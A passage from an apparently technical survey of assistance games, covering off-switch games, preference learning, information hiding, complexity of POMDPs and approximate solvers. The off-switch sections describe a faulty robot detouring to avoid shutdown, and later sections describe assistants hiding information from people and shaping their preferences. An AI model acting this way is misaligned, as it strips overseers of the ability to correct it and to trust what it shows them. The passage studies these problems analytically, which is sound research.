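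Carey then considers a robot whose programmers have forced it to obey shutdown orders. The person can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where the person could stop it if a detour is available. Offering the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so nobody gains anything. Compensating the robot exactly for what it loses by shutting down works if the detour carries a small penalty, but fails if the detour brings a small gain.

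One reply is that the robot's prior is at fault. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly describes Carey's result as a problem that can arise when a system's uncertainty about the reward function is not appropriately specified. The numbers in the game partly support this reply. Suppose people order a shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time and always order one when they need it. If the faulty robot assigned a probability of just 0.6% to having the sign wrong, the order would make it shut down.

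Carey accepts that the theorems hold if the prior and the reward function are correct. But the designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so they would have to use approximations, which can contain errors. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

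*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether the behaviour of agents that are uncertain about their reward is desirable or a flaw. According to Carey, Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct posterior does not lower the expected reward by departing from human recommendations. Both sides can accept this proof, but they disagree about whether it is safe to rely on the posterior being correct precisely when someone needs the off switch.

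### When the truth has a prior probability of zero

The faulty robot never learns about its mistake because its prior gives the mistake zero probability, just as the pie-baking assistant could never learn that someone wanted rhubarb. The inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac describe limits what a robot can learn from one action, but no number of actions can raise a prior of zero.

The robot can also become confident in a wrong answer. The host with β = 2 from the earlier example considers only tea and coffee, and expects 2% of a guest's steps to go the wrong way. But this guest wants water, which is available at both ends. Over ten visits, her first step is left six times and right four times. That lead of two makes the host 99.97% sure that she wants tea. In the off-switch game, a robot this certain would wait only for someone who errs less than 0.03% of the time.

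More evidence usually makes this worse. If the guest keeps stepping left 60% of the time, the host's belief in the leading candidate approaches certainty. An agent's belief tends to concentrate on whichever candidate predicts the behaviour best, even if none predicts it well.

The host could notice the problem by checking its predictions. If the guest wanted tea, she would step right four or more times in ten only about once in 50,000 sets of visits. The host could also include the possibility that her steps have nothing to do with tea or coffee and are equally likely to go either way. Even if the host gave this explanation a prior of only 1%, its probability would rise above 99%. The host still wouldn't know that she wants water, but it would know that it had learned almost nothing from her steps, and it could ask her.

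Testing whether an assistant's model predicts a person's orders depends on how the assistant describes what it sees. Carey discusses a proposal in which a robot follows orders for a trial period and keeps following them if its model predicts them poorly. He imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action because it cannot tell them apart. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

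### When the person sees only part of the situation

The assistant may also be wrong about what the person knows. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot with a correct model may do best to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

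In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
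|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs the code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The expected total is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average, and the person's usual answers about modern code are correct. The expected total is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

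An assistant that wrongly assumed the person could see the code would always ask, expecting a payoff of 2 but getting 1. This mistake makes the assistant less useful but leaves the person in control. With the correct model, the assistant would do better on average, but the person would lose the chance to stop legacy code on version 2.0.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, always asking would really be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. In general, always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass all of it on. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to defer.

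Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code. When the person can see only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always asks and the expected total is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking and the total rises to 4/3. The extra information makes a better plan possible, and that plan involves less asking. In some games, adding one message to the set the assistant can send also changes its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking.

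*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to. Among other things, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must not request a shutdown when none is needed.

### When the assistant hides information

Some assistants can also affect what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person more information. They identify three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might interfere.

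One reason for an assistant to hide information is to communicate something it can't say directly. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with their other software. If it can't send a message, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person then chooses well even if they take the list at face value. If they know that the assistant does this, they also learn which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not withhold information, though it may still hide individual items. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to hide individual items either.

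The second reason is to find out what the person wants. In one example, a person chooses between two ordinary computers, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors. The assistant can learn more by making one of the person's options look like a graphics machine and watching which one they pick. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a person who takes the false appearance at face value will believe something false. If both sides can communicate freely, the assistant no longer needs to create that appearance.

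The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also shows how much better it is. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| What the person reads | Chance of the right choice | Expected utility |
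|---|---|---|
| Summary (better setting worth 4 on average) | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average | 86.5% | 3.86 |

The assistant therefore hides the manual. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The assistant hides it only because the formula assumes that people get careless when little is at stake, even after they have read in the manual which setting is better. If real readers don't behave like this, the assistant withholds information for no benefit.

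### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An assistant needs to know how often a person errs before it can decide whether to defer to them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that the assistant cannot learn this from the person's behaviour alone. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one.

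Suppose a guest steps towards the tea 98% of the time. At least three explanations predict this exactly:

- She wants tea and usually chooses well (β = 2).
- She wants coffee and usually does the opposite of what would get it (β = −2).
- She doesn't care about either drink and steps left 98% of the time out of habit.

Because all three give each step the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the assistant starts by considering the first explanation 100 times as likely as the second, it still will after a million steps. Watching the guest in other situations doesn't help, since reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves her policy the same in every situation.

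The guest's answers are behaviour too. If she says "tea", she may be telling the truth, or she may want coffee and reliably say the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simpler explanations need not lead the agent to the sensible one. The habit explanation consists of only the guest's policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. The sensible explanation also has to identify which of the guest's actions are mistakes, which is more information than her policy contains, so it may well be the most complex of the three.

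An assistant can separate these explanations only with further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because observation alone cannot establish them. Some would be enough for the guest:

- The assistant can assume a planner. With the Boltzmann formula and a known positive β, the logarithm of the odds of a left step equals β times the difference in Q. Here the logarithm is 4 and β is 2, so a step left is worth 2 more to her than a step right.
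- It can start from situations where it already knows what she wants. If it knows that she wants tea, her steps reveal β. It can then use this β elsewhere, provided that she is equally reliable there.
- It can take some of her statements as true, such as "I want tea" or "that was a mistake".

Few people would object to ruling out the possibility that a guest always does the opposite of what she wants. The problem is harder when two explanations of someone's behavior are plausible. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may prefer to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. Given the same record of purchases, an assistant that assumes the person prefers to smoke will fetch the cigarettes, while one that assumes the person wants to stop may refuse.

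### Preferences that change

So far the person has had a fixed θ. If θ changes on its own, the POMDP needs only transition probabilities for it. Suppose a guest's favourite drink switches between tea and coffee with probability 0.1 each day. An assistant that is 98% sure of tea today should be 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88% sure tomorrow, and its belief will drift towards 50% if it learns nothing more. An assistant that assumes θ is fixed gives old observations as much weight as new ones. If it has seen 30 more steps towards tea than towards coffee, it will need 30 extra steps towards coffee to return to even odds.

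If the assistant can influence θ, its designers must also decide whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using decision processes in which the agent's actions can change the person's reward function. They show that methods designed for fixed preferences can reward an agent for changing people in ways those people would not want.

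Suppose a person rates an evening at a concert 6 and an evening of short videos 2. After a week of videos, they would rate videos 8 and concerts 1. The value of an evening after that week depends on whether the assistant uses the earlier or the later preferences.

| Preferences that count | Assistant always suggests concerts | Assistant always suggests videos |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has now | 6 | 2 |
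| Those the person has at the time | 6 | 8 |
| Those the person would have after a week of videos | 1 | 8 |

The second rule gives the assistant a reason to change the person, even though the rule seems natural. The first rule removes this reason, but it would also stop the assistant from helping someone acquire a taste they would be glad to have, and the assistant would keep serving preferences the person has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the agent's goal. Each either allows undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious.

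They also find that a shorter planning horizon can partly help. In this example, the week of videos lowers the total by 7 × 4 = 28, and each later evening raises it by only 2. Under the second rule, changing the person therefore raises the total only if the assistant plans more than 21 evenings ahead. But a short horizon would also rule out useful plans that take a month.

The off switch is also weaker if the robot can influence the person's preferences. In the first example of this section, waiting was worth 6 because the person stopped the action whenever it was bad. If the robot could first persuade the person to like the action in every case, and judged the outcome by those new preferences, waiting would be worth 10 and the person would never press the switch.

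The envelope proposal of Armstrong and colleagues (2020) avoids this by using what the person would have wanted if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent cannot change that fact, but it cannot observe it either, so its estimate depends on a model of how people change without the agent. For some questions, there may be no such fact. Ma and colleagues draw on cognitive science research which holds that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them. Someone who has never thought about what cake to serve may have no preference until the assistant raises the subject.

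### Learning rewards with an inaccurate model of the world

An assistant can also misjudge what people want because it is wrong about their situation, like an observer who thinks a closed café is open. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, calculate how much such errors affect the rewards an agent learns. In their model, people compare pairs of recorded interactions and say which is better. The learner cannot see the states behind the recordings, so it forms beliefs about them using a POMDP whose probabilities it has estimated from data. If those probabilities are wrong, it attributes people's judgments to the wrong states.

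The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. It assumes that a person prefers the first recording with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D is the first recording's total reward minus the second's. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Let N be the number of comparisons and ε a bound on the average error in the learner's beliefs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with a suitable choice of settings, the error in the estimated weights is at most of the order of

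√(d / N) + √ε.

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first term. Once N is well above 1/ε, up to problem-dependent constants, the second term dominates and further comparisons barely improve the guarantee. Reducing the belief error fourfold would halve the second term.

The result gives an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the error stays this large. The limit can also be very loose, because one of its constants grows exponentially with the length of the recordings and is already about 22,000 for five steps with rewards between -1 and 1. Zolnouri and Cayci report that simulations with artificial data followed the predicted pattern.

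To bound the belief error itself, they need the hidden state to change quickly enough that old mistakes fade. Their condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how much the probabilities of the next state overlap between two different starting states, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Both are 0 if there is no overlap and 1 if the probabilities are identical. For example, if κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6.

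This condition fails if the hidden state includes a preference that never changes. If tea drinkers and coffee drinkers never switch, κ_P is 0 and the left side is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci estimate the reward weights separately, which avoids the problem for those weights. But they suggest that the hidden state could represent a user's intent, and their guarantee would not cover an intent that stays fixed throughout a conversation. They acknowledge that the condition may be too strict when the hidden state changes slowly or almost predictably.

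The theorem also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, their comparisons can mislead the learner even when it knows every hidden state.

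## How hard are these problems to solve exactly?

The Bellman equation over beliefs defines the best behaviour for most of the assistants described so far, but finding that behaviour requires solving the equation. The most direct method is to list every policy tree and keep the best one. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, there are 2,187 trees for three steps, about 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five. Good algorithms discard most of these trees early. The question for complexity theory is whether any algorithm could avoid this growth in every case.

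The theory deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether some policy has an expected reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. The results below use six classes of problem:

- **P**: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time is at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.
- **RP**: a randomised polynomial-time algorithm never says yes wrongly, and says yes with at least some fixed probability when that is the right answer.
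- **NP**: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP**: an algorithm can find the answer in exponential time.
- **NEXP**: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is itself exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so it is among the hardest there. P is known to be smaller than EXP. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE also differ from one another, but nobody has proved it.

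### One agent with a fixed horizon

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis established the basic results for a single agent in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent sees the state, the problem is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite or infinite. If the state is hidden and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This result assumes the horizon is no longer than the description of the problem; otherwise a few digits could specify a horizon of a billion steps.

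Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can follow one sequence of actions and observations to the end, note its value, then go back one step and try the next branch, storing only the branch it is on. But it visits every branch, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon. If PSPACE is larger than P, as most researchers believe, solving the problem takes superpolynomial time in the worst case with any algorithm.

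### No final step

With an infinite horizon, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for both discounted and undiscounted total reward. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, the problem is also undecidable when the agent maximises its average reward per step.

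The result for discounted reward may seem surprising, because discounting makes the distant future almost worthless. If every reward is between 0 and 1, everything after the first T steps adds at most

γ^T / (1 − γ)

to the total. An agent that accepts an error of 0.01 can therefore plan for 66 steps if γ is 0.9, or 917 steps if γ is 0.99, and ignore the rest. An algorithm can always do this in principle, so the best discounted value is computable to any accuracy. By computing it more and more accurately, the algorithm will eventually find out whether the value is above or below K, unless it equals K exactly. In that case the algorithm never learns that it can stop. The undecidability therefore comes from exact ties, which matter little to an assistant. Without discounting, there is no such limit on what the later steps can add, so this argument fails.

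Accepting some error makes the discounted problem solvable, but finding a solution can still take a long time. With two possible observations, a plan for 66 steps has to cover about 7 × 10¹⁹ histories. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

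### Is a preference that never changes easier?

These results cover hidden states of every kind. In most assistance problems, the only hidden quantity is the person's preference, which stays the same, and this sometimes makes the problem much easier to solve exactly. Suppose an assistant can ask any of five yes-or-no questions repeatedly, with independent errors in the answers. There are 10²⁰ possible records of 20 questions and answers, but the belief depends only on how often the person gave each answer to each question. There are about 10 million such tallies, and for a fixed set of questions their number grows only polynomially with the total number of times they are asked.

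This shortcut fails when the assistant's actions change the situation, because the order then matters. Fern and Tadepalli prove in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon, even if every action has a predictable effect. In the worst case, helping someone with a fixed, hidden goal is therefore as hard as solving a general finite-horizon POMDP.

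A simple example shows why these problems are hard. An assistant and a person take turns setting the switches in a room, each switch once. The person sets hers by tossing a coin. She has one hidden wish from a known list, where each wish has a form such as "lamp on, or music off, or heating on". As soon as her wish holds, she says thank you and the task ends with a reward of 1. The assistant can be certain of this reward only if it has a strategy that satisfies every wish on the list, however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem in logic.

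The answer to the exact question can depend on differences that hardly matter. With 50 equally likely wishes and 20 coin tosses, a strategy that fails for one wish after one particular sequence of tosses is not perfect, but its expected reward is only about 0.00000002 lower than that of a perfect strategy.

Fern and Tadepalli also study an easier kind of problem, in which the person accepts the assistant's action if it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. Some versions are still PSPACE-complete, some are NP-complete, and some can be solved in polynomial time. In all of them, a short-sighted assistant's regret, which is how much less it achieves than an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the initial probabilities of the goals. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, equal to the average of log₂(1 / P(g)) over the goals g, weighted by P(g).

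The bound is easiest to derive when the goal fully determines what the person does next. For each possible next action, the assistant adds up the probabilities of the goals that lead to it, then suggests the action with the largest total. If the person does something else, the goals that fit that action had at most half of the remaining probability, so each ignored suggestion rules out at least half of it. The true goal g is never ruled out, so the person can ignore at most log₂(1 / P(g)) suggestions. The average of this limit over the goals is the entropy.

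For four goals with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.75. The person will therefore ignore fewer than two suggestions on average, no matter how long the task is. If the assistant's prior may be wrong, it can instead treat all goals as equally likely. With 1,000 goals, the person then ignores at most nine suggestions, whichever goal they have.

This is compatible with the hardness results because a policy can be close to the best even when no one can compute the best one. The guarantee depends on wrong help being harmless, as it was in the doorman game but not in Burning Room, where a single wrong guess could destroy the pet.

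### When the assistant must also learn the model

So far, the assistant has known how people with each preference behave. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study agents that have to learn this from experience. At the start of each episode, chance picks one of M decision processes, and the agent is not told which. For an assistant, these could be M types of user. If there are S states and A actions, some problems require at least on the order of

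(SA)^M

episodes before the agent can find even an approximately optimal policy.

With ten states and ten actions, this is about 10,000 episodes for two types of user and 10 billion for five, ignoring constants. The bound is on how much experience the agent needs, so a faster computer would not help. Kwon and colleagues also give conditions under which a polynomial number of episodes is enough. The most important condition is that the M processes behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart.

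The worst-case bound doesn't apply to an assistant that starts with a correct observation model. Such a model can save an enormous number of episodes, which is a reason to build in assumptions about people even though those assumptions can cause errors.

### Two agents with different information

Decentralised POMDPs, in which the members of a team each make private observations, are harder still. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, 2000) proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems, which is widely believed but unproven for POMDPs. If EXP and NEXP differ, even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

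The proof uses a puzzle in which the goal is to fill a square grid with tiles, but certain tiles may not be placed next to each other. Two agents each receive a random position, one binary digit at a time, and each must name a tile for its own position. They lose 1 if their positions are the same but their tiles differ, if their positions are adjacent and their tiles don't fit together, or if either breaks a rule about the tile in the top left corner.

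Neither agent knows the other's position, so to be sure of never losing, both must answer from the same complete and correct tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, giving out the two positions takes only 40 steps, but each agent's policy must include a tile for each of more than a million squares. A single agent that saw both positions could work out an answer for each pair separately. With two agents, each tile in one policy must fit every tile in the other that it might be paired with, so the planner cannot choose the tiles one at a time.

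In a longer version of the paper, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove that two-agent problems remain NEXP-complete even when the agents' observations together reveal the full state. Assistance games have this property because the person sees everything, including their own preference θ. But assistance games are easier to solve, because θ is the person's only private information and it never changes.

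Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the coordinator's POMDP as exponentially less complex than a general decentralised POMDP. But they warn that the reduced problem can still be very hard to solve, partly because it has so many actions.

### Counting the coordinator's choices

At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. If |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions available to the person and the assistant, the number of choices is

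|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|.

With 10 preference parameters and 10 actions for each player, there are 10¹⁰ rules and so 10¹¹ joint choices at every step. An eleventh preference parameter would multiply the number of joint choices by ten.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their planner works backwards from the last step and considers one plan for the assistant at a time. Each plan names an action a for now and a later plan v(h) for every action h the person might take. Once this plan is fixed, the planner knows how the assistant will respond to anything the person does. It can then work out the best action for a person with parameter θ without considering what people with other parameters would do:

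α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_h Σ T(s, a, h, s′) α_v(h)(s′, θ), with the sum over all next states s′.

Here α(s, θ) is the plan's value if the state is s and the parameter is θ, and the reward depends only on these two. In the example with ten parameters and ten actions, the planner makes 100 comparisons in a given state, one for each pair of parameter and action, instead of evaluating 10¹⁰ rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. If the person is noisily rational, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over the person's actions h, weighted by the probability of each.

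They timed both methods on the cooking task with two ingredients. The standard method used up the computer's 16 GB of memory when there were more than three recipes.

| Possible recipes | Standard method (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

The modified update was about 60 times faster with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. These speedups are plausible given the number of candidate plans each method has to consider. Each player has three actions, which are to prepare either of the two ingredients or to wait. For a two-turn task, the standard method has 27⁴ candidate plans (about 530,000) with two recipes and 81⁴ (about 43 million) with three. The number of plans therefore grows 81-fold, and its measured time rose 89-fold. The modified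 update has 81 candidate plans regardless of the number of recipes.

Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds. The modified update still requires checking every way of matching the person's possible actions with later plans. If both players have ten actions, there are 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ candidate plans for just two turns, before the planner discards any. Malik and colleagues stopped computation from growing exponentially with the number of possible preferences, but it still grows with the number of actions available to the person.

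### The limit for efficient algorithms

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that some obstacle of this kind is unavoidable. In their repeated game, the assistant sees only the person's action before it responds. If there are 10 possible preferences and each player has 10 actions, each player has 10¹⁰ policies, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. As in Malik and colleagues' method, the person's best policy is easy to find once the assistant's is fixed, but choosing the assistant's policy is hard.

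Suppose a guest wants one particular drink and can press one of k buttons to have the assistant bring one of several trays, each holding certain drinks. A policy assigns a tray to each button, and the guest is satisfied if any of the assigned trays holds the right drink. If all the drinks are equally likely, the best policy uses the k trays that together hold the most different drinks. Finding those trays is the maximum coverage problem.

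A natural method is to keep adding the tray that covers the most new drinks. Suppose there are six drinks, two buttons, and three trays holding drinks {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The method picks the tray with four drinks first and can then add only one more, for a total of five, although the other two trays together cover all six.

The method can never do much worse than this. If some choice of k trays covers every drink, at each step one of those trays covers at least 1/k of the drinks still missing. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the drinks are missing. This fraction is 1/4 for k = 2 and about 0.35 for k = 10, and approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The method therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

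In general, the person's actions have effects of their own and are not only signals. But each extra pairing of an action with a response still adds less when there are already many others, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to reach the same 63% in polynomial time. They measure success by assistance regret, which for a fraction α is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players actually received).

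For α = 1 − 1/e and T rounds, their algorithms keep this regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore approaches zero, but reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which a string of the person's actions stands for a new assistant policy, the regret falls to the order of √T, and reducing the regret per round tenfold takes only about 100 times as many rounds.

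No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e (about 63%) unless RP = NP, which most researchers consider false. The proof relies on Feige's 1998 theorem that, given a collection of trays, it is NP-hard to tell whether some k of them cover every drink or no k of them cover much more than 63%. If an efficient learning algorithm could guarantee 70%, for example, someone could run it on the drinks game for a polynomial number of rounds and look at the trays it chose. If those trays covered clearly more than 63% of the drinks, some k trays must cover them all. Counting the drinks is easy, so this test would never report a cover that doesn't exist. It would therefore be an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

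The problem is this hard only when the person can send many different signals. If the person can say only yes or no and the assistant has 100 possible responses, there are just 10,000 assistant policies, and a computer can try them all.

The positive result does not carry over directly to the assistance games of earlier sections. In the repeated game, what the assistant learns about θ in one round may not help it in the next, because the preference may have changed. In a sequential game, θ stays the same, the actions change the state, and the assistant can use what it learned earlier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem. The hardness result does carry over, because a single round of the drinks game is already a short sequential game. Finding even a rough approximation to the best pair of policies can therefore be too hard for an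 efficient algorithm.

Their guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant must name the right preference to earn a reward of 1. If an opponent can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far, it can hold their average reward to 1/2, although some fixed pair of policies would have averaged at least 2/3. The guarantee therefore covers people whose preferences change over time only if those changes don't depend on what the assistant does.

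### When observations are informative

The hard POMDPs in these proofs reveal very little about the hidden state until it is too late to use the information. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) excludes such cases by assuming that clearly different beliefs always lead to clearly different predictions about the next observation. An agent can then forget the distant past and still choose well, because it can approximately reconstruct its belief from recent observations.

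This makes it possible to find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n) for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The method is therefore far from practical, but Golowich and colleagues show that it is about as fast as possible under a standard conjecture. Their condition doesn't restrict how the state changes, so it allows a preference that never changes, which is an advantage over the condition Zolnouri and Cayci need for their bound on the belief error.

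Whether an assistance problem meets the condition depends on how much the person's behaviour reveals about their preferences. For two possible preferences, the measure is the difference between the probabilities they give each action. For the guest at the counter, this difference is 0.96 if β is 2. If β is 0.2, it is only 0.2, and the agent has to remember a longer history. While the person is away, as in the pie example, the difference is zero and the condition fails.

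It also fails if the guest might want water, which is at both ends of the counter. A host who is certain she wants water and one who thinks tea and coffee are equally likely both expect her to step left half the time, so her next step cannot distinguish these two beliefs.

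## How well do approximate methods work?

The results in the previous section concern exact solutions and worst cases. An assistant can often do well with an approximate method, as long as the method accounts for how the answer to a question could improve the assistant's later actions.

### Pretending that the uncertainty will vanish

In *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced a very simple approximation called QMDP. The solver first works out Q_MDP(s, a), the value of each action for an agent that can see the state. At belief b, the agent then takes the action

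argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a).

This is fast because the solver needs only one number for each state and action. But it values every action as if the agent will see the state from the next step onwards.

Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Serving the right drink is worth 10, serving the wrong one −10, and either ends the task. The assistant can also wait at no penalty, or ask at a penalty of 1 and always get a true answer. The discount factor is 0.9. An assistant that knew what the guest wanted would serve it at once for a reward of 10, so QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and asking a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

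| Action at even odds | QMDP's estimate | True value if the assistant acts optimally afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Serve either drink | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 |

The assistant therefore waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same choice at the next step and waits again, always expecting 9 but never getting anything. An assistant using QMDP never asks in this problem, however small the penalty for asking, because QMDP assumes that waiting will reveal the answer without any penalty.

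If the assistant couldn't wait, it would ask, but not because the answer is informative. QMDP would also assign a value of 8 to a question whose answer was pure noise.

QMDP can be optimal in some problems, although *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes its policies as inherently suboptimal. In the tiger problem, where listening is 85% accurate, QMDP listens until it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. It then opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, as the optimal policy does. If listening is only 65% accurate, QMDP opens a door after a lead of four growls, when it should wait for five.

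According to *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), methods of this kind work quite well when informative actions are also rewarding in themselves. The doorman assistant used one. Lazarski and Fisac use a two-player version of QMDP that is exact when the person's first action can reveal the goal.

QMDP's estimate is never below the best achievable value, because seeing the state can only help. In *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) describe a tighter upper limit by Hauskrecht, the Fast Informed Bound, which takes some account of what the agent will fail to see. It calculates

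α(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ maxₐ′ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) α(s′, a′), with the inner sum over all next states s′.

The agent must now choose one next action a′ for each observation, even if several next states could have produced it. But the calculation still starts from a known state s. If the only hidden quantity is a preference that never changes, s and the observation together determine the next state. The formula then gives the same values as QMDP, so the guest's assistant would still wait.

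### Planning for a limited set of beliefs

The list of vectors that an exact solver stores can grow enormously with every extra step. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) describe in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, prevents this growth by keeping at most one vector for each belief in a chosen set B. To update the vector for a belief b, it takes three steps:

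1. For every action a, observation o and old vector α, calculate γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) α(s′) for each state s. This is the contribution from observing o and then following the plan behind α.
2. For every action, choose the old vector that is best at b for each observation, and add the chosen contributions to R(s, a).
3. Keep the result for the action that is best at b.

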